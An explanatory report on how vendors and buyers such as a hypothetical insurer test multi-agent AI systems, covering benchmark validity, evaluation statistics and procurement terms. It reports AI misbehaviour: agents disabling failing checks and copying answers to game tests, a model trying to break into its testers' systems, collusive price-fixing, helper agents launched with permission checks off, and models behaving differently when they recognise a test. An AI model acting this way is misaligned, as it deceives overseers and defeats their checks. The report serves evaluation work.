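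Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, came closer to that comparison when it set agents to find security flaws in software. One group coordinated its search, while the agents in the other worked independently on sections assigned to them. The coordinated agents built their own tools and learned to specialise. They could also choose where to look, an advantage separate from communication. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the two approaches found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens. The red team notes that when one agent misses a flaw in this experiment, the other agents' work isn't affected, and that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another, as the insurer's do.

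Both tests measure capability. The safety chapters of the Fable 5.1 card cover subjects such as malicious use, hidden instructions in documents and honesty, but none of their headings mentions a test of interacting agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes safety tests of the model as an agent in Claude Code and on a computer. These tests left out the extra safeguards that customers get, so the results apply more to the model than to the product.

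While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. A vendor that tested only the main agent's answers could easily miss this problem, because those answers might still be good.

A section heading suggests that Anthropic may now treat groups of agents as a safety matter as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for the models that Anthropic released in November, lists a section of the alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm".

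Outside testers have already found a safety problem that a test without competing agents could not have revealed. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, put Claude Fable 5 in competition with two other models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. In the company's other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance could account for some of the difference. Andon Labs also suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents far more often.

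### Who should run the tests

Vendors have good reasons to test their own agents. They know which tools the agent uses and which customers complain, and they can test a version months before anyone else sees it. Keeping the test tasks private also helps, because published tasks can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Scoring criteria can also be commercially sensitive, and Lu and colleagues found that their partner companies were cautious about sharing them.

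The same company chooses the tasks, the scorer and the threshold, decides which results to publish, and makes money when the agent passes. This can produce a flattering score even if nobody cheats. A developer with a release date to meet may decide that a difficult claim is unrealistic and drop it from the test set, and the buyer will never learn that it was there.

Publishing detailed results helps outsiders judge a vendor's tests, but only to a point. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. For Mythos 5.2, it reported that in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, the model showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little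 or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism seems fair, and outsiders could make it only because Anthropic had published the 43% figure. Most developers in the AI Agent Index have not published results that outsiders could criticise in this way.

A vendor that keeps its test tasks private so they stay out of training data could still let an outside evaluator inspect them under a confidentiality agreement and run them on the finished product. The evaluator would need the vendor's help to understand what the agent is for.

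Even an honest and well-checked vendor can test only the parts of a system it has. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as joint products, in which the platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. If the insurer bought its fraud agent from one company and its payment agent from another, neither vendor would have the whole system to test.

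## How buyers test agents before and after purchase

The insurer will have all four agents in one place, along with real claims and the staff who used to decide them, so it can run tests that no vendor can. But it knows much less about how the vendor arrived at its scores. A careful buyer therefore uses the vendor's evidence to decide whether to continue the evaluation, then decides whether to buy based on its own tests. The insurer's figures below are invented.

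### Putting a price on each kind of error

The goal "handle household claims" is too vague to test. If the goal is "pay every valid claim the right amount within two days, and refuse the rest", a tester can count the agent's errors. The insurer then works out what each kind of error costs, which the vendor can't do.

Suppose that paying a false claim costs the insurer $300 on average, and refusing a valid one costs $900, including staff time spent on the complaint and the loss of some customers. Two systems each decide 1,000 claims and get 50 wrong, so both score 95%.

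| | False claims paid | Valid claims refused | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 10 | 40 × $300 + 10 × $900 = $21,000 |
| System B | 10 | 40 | 10 × $300 + 40 × $900 = $39,000 |

System B's errors cost nearly twice as much, which the scores don't show. The table also leaves out what a wrong refusal costs the customer, so the insurer may want a stricter limit on refusals than its own costs alone would justify.

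### Asking the vendor for evidence

Most vendors publish very little about their tests, but they may show a serious customer more in private. The insurer can reasonably ask how many claims the vendor used, how many attempts the agents had at each, what counted as a pass and how many errors of each kind the agents made. It should also ask which model and tools the vendor tested. A vendor that keeps its test set private might still let the insurer read thirty of the claims in confidence.

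Even then, the insurer can't see what the vendor left out, such as earlier runs that scored 88%. The vendor's evidence is therefore more useful for rejecting a product than for choosing one. For example, a vendor that can't say how many claims it tested probably hasn't tested many.

### Testing on the insurer's own claims

The insurer can build its private test set from a few hundred past claims that reflect its normal business, plus a group of rare, expensive ones. It should report scores for the two groups separately, because the second will lower the average. Past decisions may be wrong, so two experienced claims handlers should decide each claim afresh and settle any disagreements.

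The vendor shouldn't see the answers. If it learns exactly which claims failed, it can adjust the agents to pass those claims without fixing the underlying fault. The insurer can describe the fault in general terms ("it misreads policies that cover two properties") and withhold the details. The claims themselves are harder to keep secret, because many agents run on the vendor's servers, which receive each claim. A contract can forbid the vendor from storing them.

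Google DeepMind has piloted a way to run proprietary benchmarks inside cryptographically secure environments. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as a way to build trust in such tests. An insurer may eventually be able to use something similar to test a vendor's agents without handing over its customers' files.

The insurer should also give the same claims to its current staff, leaving out the people who wrote the answer key. Agents that score 95% do better than staff who score 92%, but worse than staff who score 99%. Whoever marks the decisions shouldn't know which came from the agents. The same claims are also worth running through a cheaper alternative, such as the insurer's existing software or a single agent that does the whole job.

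In all these tests the insurer can see what the system decided, but it needs traces from the vendor to find out which of the four agents caused a mistake.

### Running the agents without letting them act

Past claims are more complete than live ones because the file already holds everything staff collected before deciding. The insurer can test the agents on claims as they arrive by running the agents in "shadow mode". The agents process each new claim alongside the staff, but only the staff's decision counts, and the staff don't see the agents' answers. The payment agent needs a dummy payment system that returns the usual confirmation without moving money.

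A senior handler then reviews every claim where the staff and the agents disagreed, since either could be right. The handler should also check a sample of the claims where they agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

Shadow mode can't reproduce all the conditions of live use. If the intake agent would have asked the customer for a photograph but the staff member asked for a receipt, nobody finds out what the photograph would have shown. Fraudsters can't adapt to a system that isn't yet making decisions. A trial in a calm month contains no storm claims, though the insurer could replay the claims from an old storm at their original pace.

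If the trial goes well, the insurer can let the agents pay small claims first and have staff check a sample of the payments before it raises the limit.

### Setting thresholds

The insurer should set its acceptance thresholds before the trial begins, because a disappointing result can start to look acceptable once people have spent months on a project.

The trial must include enough claims to test the limit for each kind of error. If a system makes no errors of a certain kind in *n* claims, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that the agents refuse fewer than 1% of valid claims, the insurer needs to test about 300 valid claims with no wrong refusals, or about 470 with one. If the agents wrongly refuse none of 50 valid claims, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. These calculations assume that future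 claims will resemble the ones in the trial.

### Testing again after updates

The vendor may change the model, the instructions or a tool on its own servers, and the insurer won't necessarily notice. The contract should require notice before an update and let the insurer stay on the old version while it tests the new one. As a backup, the insurer can run the same hundred claims every week. An agent's answers vary even without an update, so one changed decision means little, but ten would be a good reason to call the vendor.

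The insurer also needs to retest after making its own changes, because new policy wording could confuse the coverage agent even if the vendor has changed nothing. Keeping some claims out of the early tests leaves unused ones for testing later versions.

### What companies do in practice

There is little good evidence on how many buyers go through these steps. The news site VentureBeat has run monthly surveys on the narrower question of whether companies let changes to their code and systems go live based on automated tests, without human review. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they either allowed this for certain changes or were working towards it within a year. The July figure was 75% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

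Companies may have become more cautious, but the surveys are too weak to show how much. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. The two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August group had the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). This can't explain the whole drop, because the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

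In the same surveys, the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. Few companies adopt new testing tools so quickly, so the two groups probably differed in ways that VentureBeat didn't measure. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future doubled, from 20% to 42%. Plumb calls that increase statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance, not for who chose to answer.

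The June survey makes the trend even harder to interpret. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) reports the June figure as 66% of 157 respondents, all at companies with at least 100 employees. If that percentage includes companies without autonomous agents, the comparable August figure is 47%.

In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed its tests and then failed a customer within the past year, compared with half in June. These figures show that the problem is common, but they don't measure how often tests miss a fault, because companies that release more features have more chances of a failure. In June, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, and the weakness respondents named most often was a poor match with real-world outcomes, as Machine Learning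 Times reports.

A November survey of 101 quality and technology leaders at American companies found that 57% of the companies had generative AI in production, but only 15% had a testing approach designed for AI. Of the companies with AI in production, 37% (roughly 21 of 58) had no named team responsible for its quality, according to Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026). QualiZeal, which published the survey with the analyst firm HFS Research, sells software testing and so has an interest in finding that companies test too little.

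### How governments buy

Public buyers have to publish their terms, so their practice is easier to follow. In the United States, two White House memoranda from April 2025 set the framework. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. An agency that can't inspect the model or its data has to test it another way, for example by sending it queries and observing the answers. M-25-22 directed agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, based its new AI contract clause on that memorandum, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

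GSA issued the clause as a temporary policy ahead of formal rulemaking, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. Its main terms let the government run automated assessments of a contractor's language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft let agencies run such tests unannounced, on benchmarks the contractor hadn't seen (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). The insurer would likewise keep its test claims from the vendor.

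The clause also gives a contractor seven calendar days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or degrades its performance. This is a useful precedent, but it would not be enough for the insurer, because the vendor decides whether a change has made things worse. The vendor might never report an update that improves average performance but makes the system much worse at handling storm claims. If the report came a week after the change, a system that settles 500 claims a day would already have settled 3,500.

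Government buyers still have a limited view of vendors' own tests. An early draft of GSA's AI clause required contractors to disclose known limitations and how they tested for bias, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. By June, GSA had added an exception for trade secrets, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists among the protections for contractors. The final version requires contractors to supply documentation and testing methods on request, but Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that this duty relates to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from a 2025 executive order. An agency might therefore learn how a contractor tested for political bias but not how it tested for accuracy.

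GSA also runs USAi, a service where federal agencies can try out and compare models before they buy. GSA launched it in August 2025 with dashboards for tracking performance. It was free at first, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer argues that agencies have been repeatedly solving the same problems in separate pilots, and that AI improves so fast that a long trial can be out of date by the time it ends.

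Both points are fair and apply to companies too. But a central team can't tell whether a model suits one agency's work. GSA seems to recognise this. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST now calls CAISSI. According to GSA, the two plan to test models in real federal workflows and write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use for their own assessments. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they will build tools for measuring performance after deployment.

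Other governments have published advice for their own buyers. Britain's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells civil servants to involve procurement colleagues from the start, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers model clauses for AI contracts.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

A buyer without the staff to run its own benchmark may one day be able to send its data to NIST. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two ways to take part: data providers can submit an unpublished dataset and a task to see how leading models perform, and developers can submit a model to see how it compares with others. NIST publishes the results with the names of the organisations that submitted the models.

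The programme began with three tasks, in which a model receives text and an image and replies in text:

- **Quantum dots:** 641 trials on controlling tiny semiconductor devices.
- **Human genetics:** 10,000 trials on checking variations in the genome.
- **Public safety:** 3,000 trials on recognising emergencies in images.

NIST scores the public-safety task with a detection cost function, a type of measure that usually weights missed events and false alarms by how much each matters. The insurer similarly weighted its two kinds of error.

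The insurer could offer photographs of storm damage, for example, and learn which model judges them best. This would help it choose a model for one agent, but the current tasks don't involve agents that use tools or pass work to one another. The programme is also accepting very few outside datasets in its first phase. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that participants shouldn't expect similar results on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible with many more datasets.

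NIST is also working with organisations that adopt AI in healthcare, financial services and education. Stevie Bergman of CAISI said in May that the aim was to help them choose the best system for their purposes. She said the work would include pilots and evaluations and lead to published guidelines. At the same event, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, said that developers probably know how to measure systems reasonably well compared with many of the organisations that deploy them. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports both remarks. If Bogen is right, many buyers will need the vendor's help even with their own tests.

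### Questions for the vendor

The insurer can turn this into seven questions whose answers would each change what it does next.

| Question | What the insurer decides from the answer |
|---|---|
| How many claims are behind each 95%, and how many errors of each kind were there? | Whether the product deserves a trial |
| Did you test the same model, instructions and tools that we would get? | Whether to give the scores any weight |
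| Which kinds of claim did you leave out? | Which claims staff will continue to handle |
| Can we run our own claims without you keeping them or seeing the answers? | Whether one private test set can serve for later versions too |
| Will we get traces from all four agents, including the records they pass on? | Whether a person must approve each payment |
| How much notice will we get of an update, and can we delay it? | Whether to allow updates without a retest |
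| Have you tested all four agents together, from the customer's form to the payment? | Whether to pay for that test before giving the system access to money |

Few buyers seem to ask for tests of interacting agents. VentureBeat's published results concern failures of "an AI agent or LLM feature" and don't distinguish agents that work together. GSA's clause covers assessments of "the LLM", and NIST's programme tests one model at a time. None of these sources gives an example of a buyer asking for a test of interacting agents, although some buyers may do so in private negotiations. An insurer that wants such a test can cite Singapore's guidance, which recommends them.

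## Checking that a benchmark score is sound for a single agent

Testers need a sound score for each agent to tell how interaction affects the results. Suppose the insurer's four agents each scored 95% alone but settle only 86% of claims correctly together. The handoffs may be causing errors, or the vendor's benchmark may have overstated an agent's accuracy. If the coverage agent would have decided only 86% of these claims correctly by itself, the benchmark is at fault and the handoffs may be fine.

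A score can be misleading because the tasks don't resemble the job, the scorer makes mistakes, the agent found the answers instead of working them out, or the sample is too small. Checking in that order makes sense because a larger sample makes the score more precise but doesn't correct for the wrong tasks.

### Tasks that represent the job

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its users think it measures. The insurer wants to know how well the coverage agent decides the insurer's own claims, so the mix of claims in the test matters. Suppose the agent gets 98% of simple claims right and 68% of complicated ones. On a test set of 90 simple claims and 10 complicated ones, it scores about 95%. If 40% of the insurer's claims are complicated, the agent gets 86% right overall.

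An agent can also pass tasks without having the ability they are supposed to test. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the forerunner of the τ²-bench customer-service test. An agent built on GPT-4o passed fewer. Some tasks involved impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an empty reply counted as a correct refusal.

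A similar flaw in the test could inflate the score of the insurer's fraud agent. If 95 of the 100 test claims are honest, an agent that approves every claim without reading it scores 95%. The vendor should test such an agent first and report its score next to the fraud agent's.

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the ability being tested can pass its tasks and agents without it can't. It has outcome validity if the scorer passes only the tasks that the agent completed, and all of them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

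Under the checklist, benchmark developers should write a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists, and clear out leftover files before the next task starts. They should also look closely at odd results. If an agent keeps failing easy tasks, some of those tasks may be impossible, and if it passes only the hard ones, it may have found a shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Other researchers have started to use the checklist too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark of scientific work and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

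Construct validity is harder to establish for a broad property such as safety. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Four of the models show how far the results diverged:

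| Unsafe results | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

The researchers measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They got 0.10, no more agreement than they would expect from random orderings. The rankings differed partly because the benchmarks measure different risks, and a model can be good at refusing to help criminals but bad at spotting a trick. InjecAgent also gave 10 of the 12 models a score of zero, so it could hardly rank them.

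The gap between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, because both test the same kind of attack. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that the 100% rates reflect a real weakness, since models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. That rules out a problem specific to one workplace, but a scoring error that affected all of them would also produce similar rankings. Either way, the insurer learns little from a vendor's claim that its agent "passed a safety benchmark". The insurer's agents read documents that strangers send in, so it needs a test with hostile instructions hidden in claim forms.

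### Errors in the scoring

Simple scoring rules fail in predictable ways. A scorer that searches the coverage agent's answer for the word "covered" also passes "not covered". A scorer that checks only whether the right customer received the right amount misses a second payment to someone else. The checklist has an item for each problem.

Even carefully written tests can pass incorrect work. This happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect because wrong fixes had passed every test.

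The answer key may also be wrong. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contain errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared results on the full set with results on the other 26 tasks. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results better, because the faulty key had marked confident, correct answers as mistakes. An insurer that has staff review the claims its agent is least sure about needs to know how well that confidence predicts correct answers, which the full set would have understated.

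If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on four claims in a hundred, an agent that judges every claim correctly scores 96%. An agent that scores 100% has reproduced the key's four mistakes, so it may have seen the key.

### Cheating and leaked answers

A private test set helps keep the answers out of a model's training data, but the agent may still find them during the test. If the insurer tests the coverage agent on old claims and gives it access to the live claims database, the agent can look up what the staff decided.

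Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's CAISI, call this solution contamination. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task. In 2025, CAISI looked for both in the records of its past tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found a published walkthrough and copied the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a failing check but disabled the check instead.

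Successful cheating was rare on those two benchmarks, at 0.3% of runs or less for each method. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, it occurred in at least 4.8% of runs. Agents there were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but some flooded the server until it stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. An error of that size could make an agent with a 90% success rate appear to have a 95% one. CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

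Newer models also cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. When one model was given a puzzle that a setup error had made unsolvable, it ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also didn't always mention it in their written reasoning.

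Cheating can leave an evaluator without a usable score. The research group METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

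The best defence against cheating is to keep the agents from seeing the answers, so the insurer should give them a copy of the database from before the staff decided the test claims. The prompt should also state what the agent may not do. After the test, someone has to read the traces. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre gave AI reviewers a list of known tricks for each benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and a category for anything unexpected. People then checked the successful cases that the reviewers found.

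### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might follow the rules during a test because it recognises the test. Models' ability to recognise tests is well established. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested while it works, or whether it then acts differently.

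BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes some runs in which Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

A model can also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

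OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did substantially better when told the test's true purpose and substantially worse when told a false one.

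Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted models' awareness of tests and safety-related behaviour shifted, in different directions for different models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed written statements of awareness and found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model because it appeared to recognise the test.

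A tester can't assume that an agent scores too high when it recognizes a test. Most research on test recognition concerns safety and honesty, and a claims agent has no obvious reason to read a policy differently in a test. It could still skip a tedious identity check when it thinks nobody is watching. The insurer can measure this by comparing how often the agent skips the check on benchmark claims and on similar live claims in shadow mode. OpenAI has started to track this kind of difference.

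### How much 100 claims can show

If the coverage agent passes all these checks and gets 95 of 100 claims right, its true accuracy could still be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For a score *p* on *n* claims, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. At the bottom of that range the agent makes more than twice as many errors as the vendor's score suggests, and at the top it makes fewer than half as many. With 950 correct out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 93% and 96%. Finding a difference between two systems takes a separate calculation, which belongs with the tests of whole systems.

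The vendor might run the same 100 claims ten times each to get 1,000 results without collecting more claims. Whether this helps depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST document also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the agent does on these particular 100 claims. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the claims that these 100 represent, which is what the insurer cares about.

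AI 800-2's two sources of uncertainty, the choice of claims and the agent's variation between runs, each add to the variance of the score. If σ_B² is the variance between claims and σ_W² is the average variance within a claim, then the variance of the average score over *n* claims with *m* runs each is

σ_B²/*n* + σ_W²/(*nm*)

More runs shrink only the second term. Only that term counts for benchmark accuracy, because the claims are fixed, but both terms count for generalized accuracy.

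Suppose the agent gets the same 95 claims right and the same five wrong on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 95%, but the interval for its generalized accuracy is still 89% to 98% after ten runs, because the vendor has tried only 100 claims. If the agent instead has a 95% chance of getting each claim right on each run, the thousand attempts are as informative as testing a thousand different claims, and the interval is 93% to 96%.

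Real agents fall somewhere in between, and a generalized linear mixed model can estimate where. In a simple version, the chance *p*ᵢ of a correct decision on claim *i* follows

log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *a* + *b*ᵢ

where *a* reflects the agent's ability and *b*ᵢ how easy the claim is. The model treats the values of *b*ᵢ as a sample from a wider distribution, usually a bell curve. Averaging *p*ᵢ over the 100 test claims gives benchmark accuracy, and averaging over the whole distribution gives generalized accuracy.

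Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Statistical mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower intervals, which are trustworthy only if the mixed models' assumptions hold. The method also estimates the difficulty of each question, which helps to find suspect ones. In one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the estimated difficulties had little relation to those the question writers had assigned.

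Neither kind of interval covers claims unlike those in the test, such as storm claims when the test set has none.

For rare, serious errors, the insurer can use the "rule of three", the source of the 3/*n* limit in its acceptance thresholds. If the payment agent pays someone twice with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no double payments in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the system settles 500 claims a day, it could still make almost five double payments a day after a trial of 300 claims with none. The 300 claims must also be different, since running 30 claims ten times each would give the insurer little information about other claims.

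The Wilson interval is slightly more cautious than the rule of three because it divides its 5% risk of error between two sides instead of placing it all on one. Li, Fung and colleagues used it for their safety results. A model with no unsafe results in 50 cases could still have a true unsafe rate of up to 7% under the Wilson interval, compared with 6% under the rule of three.

### Passing once and passing every time

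After a storm, the coverage agent may receive hundreds of nearly identical claims, and two neighbours with the same policy and the same spoiled food should get the same decision. An average score of 95% doesn't show whether they will. The repeated-pass rate, written pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent passes the same task *k* times in a row. A tester calculates it by raising each task's pass rate to the power *k* and averaging the results across tasks.

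| | Every claim has a 95% pass rate | 95 claims always pass, five always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of passing the same claim eight times running | 66% | 95% |
| Score if the majority of three runs decides | 99% | 95% |

The vendor can improve the first agent by running each claim three times and taking the majority decision, as long as the errors are independent. This doesn't help the second agent, but the vendor can find out what the five claims have in common and send similar ones to a person.

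The repeated-pass rate is easy to overestimate from a few runs. Suppose a tester runs each claim five times, works out its pass rate and raises that to the eighth power. If the true pass rate is 95% on every claim, most claims will pass all five runs and so appear perfect. The tester's estimate will average 81% instead of the correct 66%.

The safest fix is to run each task at least *k* times and count the possible groups of *k* runs in which every run passed. When that many runs are impractical, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, suggest estimating how pass rates are distributed across tasks, then calculating the repeated-pass rate from that distribution. With ten runs per task, their estimates of the chance of sixty straight passes were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the naive method. The tasks were mathematics and science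 questions, so the improvement might differ for agents that use tools.

Rabanser and colleagues, who are based at Princeton, provide the broadest evidence on how consistent agents are. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks: the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for a general assistant. They calculated 12 measures in four groups:

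- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

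Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is a task's pass rate. With enough runs, the first agent in the table would score 0.81 and the second would score 1, because always failing a task counts as perfect consistency.

Overall reliability, which combined the first three groups, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in customer service, which is a concern for a payment agent.

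Two benchmarks give limited support for conclusions about agents in general. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and AlphaEval's results suggest that a different scaffold could have changed the results. For models with an adjustable temperature, they used the least random setting, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the same instructions were reworded. A tester wrote the records that the coverage agent read in the vendor's benchmark, but at the insurer the intake agent will write them, and it may word the same facts differently from one claim to the next.

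## Why scores for separate agents do not add up to a score for the system

Suppose the vendor's benchmark survives all of those checks, and each of the insurer's four agents really does get 95% of its own work right. The insurer would like to argue as follows:

1. Each agent passed its test.
2. In the assembled system, each agent works under the same conditions as in its test.
3. Therefore the system will pass too.

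This argument would hold if "passed" meant "never makes a mistake". At 95%, the conclusion doesn't follow even when both premises are true, and conditions usually change in a real system. The argument also assumes that the agents make different mistakes and that an error stays where it started. The figures for the insurer's agents are again invented.

### Errors add up along a chain

In the simplest case, each agent gets a claim right with probability 0.95 whatever the others do, and a mistake by any of them spoils the result. The chance that all four get it right is

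0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so the system settles 81% of claims correctly even though every handoff worked. Ten such agents would manage 60%.

The earlier example, in which four 95% agents together settled 86% of claims, now looks less alarming. The system did better than multiplication predicts, which is possible because multiplying assumes that the agents' mistakes are unrelated. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give limits that hold without that assumption. If *m* agents have pass rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the chance that all of them pass is at least

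*p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)

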